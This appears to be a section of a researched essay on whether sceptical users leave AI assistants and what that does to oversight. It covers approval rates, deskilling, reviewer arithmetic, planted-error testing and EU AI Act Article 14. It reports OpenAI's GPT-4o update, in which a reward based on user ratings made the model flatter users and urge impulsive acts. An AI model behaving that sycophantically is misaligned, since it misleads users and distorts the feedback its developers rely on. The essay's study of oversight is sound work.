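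The rise in automatic approval could also occur without anyone changing their habits, if the more cautious users left. Suppose 100 people start using the agent, and 20 approve everything automatically while 80 approve each action by hand. If all 20 stay and 50 of the 80 leave, 20 of the remaining 50, or 40%, approve automatically. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users were probably unusual from the start. Comparing the same people's early and later sessions would show how much of the rise came from changing habits.

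### What long use does to the people who stay

People who keep using an assistant may lose the ability to check its work, even if they still want to. According to Suh and colleagues, a year-long study of cancer specialists by Ehsan and colleagues found that immediate improvements in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. Lee and colleagues cite an older argument by Bainbridge that may explain this loss. When a machine takes over routine work, people lose the practice they need to handle the exceptions.

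In a survey, a specialist in this position might not look like an uncritical user. She could doubt the AI as much as ever but no longer see what is wrong with a particular answer. She would also have little reason to stop using it, because her results had visibly improved.

Shorter studies have found related problems. De Jong describes research by Fernandes and colleagues in which language models improved people's performance but made them overconfident about their accuracy. Most participants sent only one prompt. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model outperformed them. De Jong notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions covers single sessions, so it can't show whether people's judgement gets worse over months. Decline isn't inevitable, though. Riedl and Bogert tracked chess players who used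 AI feedback and found that whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use it.

Users may also check less as a tool improves, and this can be reasonable. If a check takes six minutes and finding an error saves 100 minutes of repairs, checking saves time only if more than 6% of outputs are wrong. An engineer whose assistant's error rate falls from 20% to 2% would save time by no longer checking routine work, but she would miss the remaining errors.

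Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people gave the agent more freedom and got better results. The staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, or because they had stopped checking its work as closely. To tell which, researchers would need to count the errors the staff missed.

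The testers in the permission experiment became less careful within a single session, although the tool had not improved. Fifty harmless requests are some evidence that the next will be harmless too, but anyone who read the planted command should have seen that it was dangerous. Repetition alone can apparently make people pay less attention.

Harder tasks also had less human supervision. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface for software developers, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Experienced users may also take on more of the complex tasks, so the difference doesn't show that the same person checks less when a task is harder.

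### Are only uncritical users left?

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, at least three in ten developers who used AI distrusted its accuracy. About six in ten of those who used AI did so every day, probably including many who distrusted it. The available evidence therefore does not support the claim that only uncritical users remain.

Even if critical users are more likely to stop, the total number of people who stop limits how far the share of critical users can fall. Gallup's figures imply that between 7% and 22% of frequent users stop in a year. The table starts with 1,000 frequent users, 300 of whom distrust their assistant, and shows what share of the remaining users would be distrustful after a year if nobody new joined and nobody changed their mind.

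| | 7% of users stop | 22% of users stop |
|---|---|---|
| Distrustful users are twice as likely to stop as others | 29% | 25% |
| Everyone who stops is distrustful | 25% | 10% |

The share falls from 30% to 10% only if stopping is as common as it could be under Gallup's figures and no trusting user stops. That is very unlikely, since people also stop because of cost, a job change or an employer's decision. New users could change the mix more than departing users do, because far more people in Gallup's panel started using AI than stopped.

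Distrust only roughly predicts who checks an AI assistant's output. A developer who is tired or short of time may approve code she hasn't understood, even if she doubts her agent. Uncritical use may well be growing, but the evidence that people who keep using assistants can become less careful is stronger than the evidence that careful people are leaving in large numbers.

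## What happens to oversight if the critical users leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people unhappy with a declining product or organisation can either leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes them more likely to stay and complain. Hirschman worried about cases where the people who care most about quality leave first. For example, if the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the public schools lose those who would have pressed hardest for improvement.

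Applied to AI assistants, the argument has five steps:

1. An assistant makes errors, and some users notice more of them than others do.
2. The users who notice the most are the likeliest to stop using it.
3. Once they stop, they no longer correct its output or report its faults.
4. The remaining users notice less, so employers and developers hear about fewer faults and have less reason to fix them.
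5. Quality stays poor or gets worse, and more of the critical users leave.

The second step has little evidence behind it so far. The third assumes that critical users had been complaining to someone who could act. An engineer who fixes the code an assistant writes without reporting the errors protects her own product, but the assistant's developer learns nothing from her, whether or not she keeps using the assistant.

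The fourth step assumes that nobody else finds the faults and that the departures don't prompt repairs. A company that loses many customers has good reason to find out why. But Hirschman pointed out that competition can hide the loss. If rival products have similar faults, dissatisfied customers may move from one to another, and each company gains about as many as it loses. This could happen with AI assistants. In the Recon Analytics surveys, people who switched to Copilot replaced most of those who left it.

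### What a workplace could lose

An invented example gives an idea of the possible damage. A company has 100 people who review an assistant's output. Thirty are careful and catch 80% of its errors, and 70 are light reviewers who catch 20%. If the company assigns outputs at random, the average share of errors caught is

(30 × 80% + 70 × 20%) ÷ 100 = 38%.

If 20 of the careful reviewers leave and the others take over their work, the average falls to

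(10 × 80% + 70 × 20%) ÷ 80 = 27.5%.

The company could respond by having two people review each output. An error would then get through only if both missed it. If their misses are independent, two reviewers catch 1 − 0.62² = 62% of errors before the departures and 1 − 0.725² = 47% afterwards. That 47% is still more than the 38% one reviewer caught before the departures, but the company would pay for twice as much reviewing.

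Assuming that reviewers catch errors independently is optimistic, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. At the other extreme, all the light reviewers might catch the same obvious 20% of errors, and all the careful ones the same 80%, including the obvious ones. A second light reviewer would then catch nothing the first had missed.

| Share of errors caught | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
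| One reviewer | 38% | 27.5% |
| Two reviewers, independent | 62% | 47% |
| Two reviewers who miss the same errors | 51% | 34% |

If reviewers miss the same errors, a second reviewer raises the share of errors caught by about 13 percentage points before the departures but by less than seven afterwards. The company might do better to give its ten remaining careful reviewers the outputs in which an error would do the most harm, instead of assigning work at random. The average share of errors caught would still be 27.5%, but these reviewers would catch 80% of the errors in the most important eighth of the work.

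The example depends on the remaining reviewers taking over the work of those who left, but many people check only the output they asked for themselves. Suppose each of the 100 people receives ten wrong outputs a month and reviews nobody else's. Together they miss 620 of the 1,000. If 20 careful people go back to working by hand, the other 80 receive 800 wrong outputs and miss 580. The average share caught has fallen, but nobody checks less carefully than before, and 40 fewer of the assistant's errors get through, though the people who left will make some errors of their own. If the company keeps producing the same amount with AI, the remaining 80 people receive all 1,000 wrong outputs and miss 725. The danger to oversight is greatest where careful reviewers leave but the amount of AI-generated work doesn't fall.

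### How user ratings shape later models

Critical users could also affect people outside their workplace, because developers use ratings and usage data to train and select models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Before a release, OpenAI also tests the new model with a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between responses and how they use the model. If critical users have left, their opinions are missing from both the training and the test.

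User approval misled OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

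OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' reactions, a decision it has since called wrong. It completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

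This is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, but it does not show what happens when critical users leave. The people who approved of the update were current users, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests critics had already left. Ratings can evidently favour agreeable answers even when a product has hundreds of millions of users of every kind.

Departures would be more likely to lead to such mistakes when users are closely divided. In another invented example, users choose between an accurate answer and a flattering but wrong one. Thirty critical users choose the accurate answer 80% of the time, and 70 others choose it 40% of the time, so it wins with 52% of the votes. If 20 critical users leave, its share falls to 45%, and a developer who trains on the majority's choice now rewards flattery. If the 70 others instead choose the accurate answer 60% of the time, the same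 departures reduce its share only from 66% to 62.5%, and it still wins.

OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with answers that please people at first and disappoint them later. It could also make the loss of critical users matter more, because a company can easily measure long-term satisfaction only among people who stay. OpenAI's plan for an extra round of testing with volunteers has a similar weakness if keen users are the most likely to volunteer. The sycophancy evaluations it decided to add to its release process are a better safeguard, provided they don't rely on users' preferences.

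### Critics who no longer use the tool

Someone who stops using an assistant may still check what it produces. An engineer who has gone back to writing her own code can review her colleagues' AI-generated code, and a lawyer who drafts by hand can read a brief that a colleague drafted with AI. Editors, auditors and regulators can also check AI output without using the tools themselves. Former users may have more power over the output as reviewers than they had as users, because a reviewer can often block a colleague's work. But reviewers may not know which mistakes are common in a tool they don't use, and the tool's developer won't learn what they find unless someone reports it.

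Surveys of developers suggest that many people who distrust AI assistants keep using them. They may complain more than they did at first, especially if their employer gives them no choice of tool.

Tests by outside organisations are another source of criticism. Artificial Analysis can put the same questions to every model whether or not a model's critics have cancelled their subscriptions. But such tests protect users only against the faults they cover, and a general benchmark won't show a company that an assistant misreads its invoices. Outside studies can also lose participants, as METR's second trial did when some of the developers keenest on AI refused to work without it.

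Critics who never use a tool may also be poor judges of it. Their distrust may be outdated, and catching most errors is not enough to make someone a good reviewer. If an assistant gets 80 of 100 tasks right, a person who rejects everything catches all 20 errors but also throws away 80 good answers. Losing the careful reviewers in the company example is serious only if they could tell good output from bad.

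### Planting errors to test reviewers

An employer who doesn't know which reviewers are careful may not notice when they leave. Airports have a similar problem, because real bombs and guns are so rare that a security officer could do the job badly for years without anyone knowing. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. When an officer suspects a threat, she presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If it did, she has to inspect the bag again without the added image.

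The method also makes threats less rare, which should help because people are worse at spotting things they seldom see. Reviewers of AI output will find errors harder to spot as assistants improve and make fewer of them.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers found the item in 79% of these tests. An officer who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item. Planted images are therefore a useful measure of how well people find real threats, although officers found a larger share of the planted items than of the real ones.

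It took many planted images to tell officers apart. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them instead of chance. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. If *r* is the reliability of a test, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

By this formula, it takes about 171 images to reach 0.8 and 386 to reach 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend a minimum of 0.8 when scores have consequences for individuals.

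Few offices could test individuals this thoroughly. If an engineer reviews 20 AI outputs a day and her employer plants an error in 3% of them, she will need about eight months to meet 100 planted errors, and the assistant may have changed by then. Measuring a whole group is much easier. In the company with 100 reviewers, about 310 planted errors before the departures and 310 afterwards would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 38% to 27.5%. Each reviewer would need to meet only three or four in each period, which would take about a week.

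The airport study is weaker evidence that planted errors make people more careful. Officers' scores rose over the four years, but the officers may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as a tenth of them each year. Training or better recruitment could also explain the rise, and the study had no comparison group that worked without planted images. Anthropic's experiment with a planted command did not test whether being caught out would make people more careful.

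Employers who copy the method would need to adapt it. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, so they could not identify officers who flagged too many harmless bags. An employer should also include outputs it knows are correct, or it may reward people for rejecting everything. The software would have to remove any planted error that a reviewer missed, or the test could put a real fault into the product. Officers who only ever see threats in planted images may also assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no planted image, which is one reason airports also need covert tests.

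### Other ways to keep criticism

Managers could limit how long anyone reviews output without a break. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes studies in which people searching for rare targets often did worse within 30 minutes, or after five to ten minutes if the task was very demanding. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, officers usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Shorter sessions might also help people who supervise coding agents, since testers in Anthropic's experiment were less likely to refuse the dangerous command late in a session. This evidence is only indirect, because an engineer reading code can set her own pace and will usually find more errors than an airport officer finds bombs. Rotation can't replace the people who have left. If tiredness isn't the problem, the company with 80 reviewers will still catch 27.5% of errors on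 average, however often it rotates them.

An employer could also ask people why they stopped using an assistant, which would recover some of the complaints that Hirschman feared an organisation would lose. But reasons ticked on a list can be unreliable, as Recon Analytics found when people blamed ads that ChatGPT did not yet have. Asking for an example of a bad output would be more useful, because someone else could check it and report the fault. Asking would also identify people who left for other reasons, such as the many British GPs whose practices did not support AI scribes.

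If an assistant indicates which answers it is unsure about, a reviewer with little time can check those first. Suppose that 20 of 100 outputs are wrong and she has time to check 30. If she chooses at random, she will see six errors on average. If she checks 30 outputs that the assistant marked as uncertain, she might see 15. But if the marked outputs include only three errors, she will see fewer than she would on average by choosing at random. The usefulness of such labels probably varies greatly between current models, because the models differ greatly in how often they respond that they don't know an answer. Labels might also persuade some critical users to stay by helping them see why the tool fails. In the experiments with soldier photographs, however, explaining a detector's errors increased reliance on it even when that reliance was unwarranted.

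The GPT-4o episode gives some support for keeping sceptics in review roles, because a few expert testers sensed a problem that the evaluations and user tests had missed. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on such judgements, even when user tests look good. One case can't establish how often testers' doubts are right, and OpenAI does not report how many harmless updates also felt slightly off to someone. The testers were also experienced model designers who spent a lot of time with each new model, so their example supports listening to critics who know the current version more than it supports listening to people who gave up an earlier one. An employer could ask a sceptical engineer to test each major update for a few hours before reviewing her colleagues' work, which would also give her a chance to revise any outdated distrust.

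### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain safety components of products and AI for sensitive uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. An ordinary coding assistant would not usually qualify. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

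According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
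- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the organisation acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. As in the company example, the second person will add less if both tend to miss the same errors.

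None of this applies yet. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

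Article 14 does not address who volunteers to oversee a system or who gives up the role. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them, but otherwise leaves deployers largely free to organise the work. If only enthusiasts came forward, an employer could therefore appoint them alone and still comply, provided they were competent and well trained.

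Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. It does not warn about the opposite mistake of rejecting good output, although an overseer who understands a system's abilities should be less likely to make it. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act makes only providers responsible for awareness of automation bias, when the bias depends partly on the people and organisations that use the system. They want the technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, which is still possible because most of the standards are unfinished.

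Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines it, must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. In Hirschman's terms, the law combines exit with voice. But the duty applies to organisations, so it does not cover an employee who quietly goes back to doing the work by hand, and her employer may never find out which errors made her stop.
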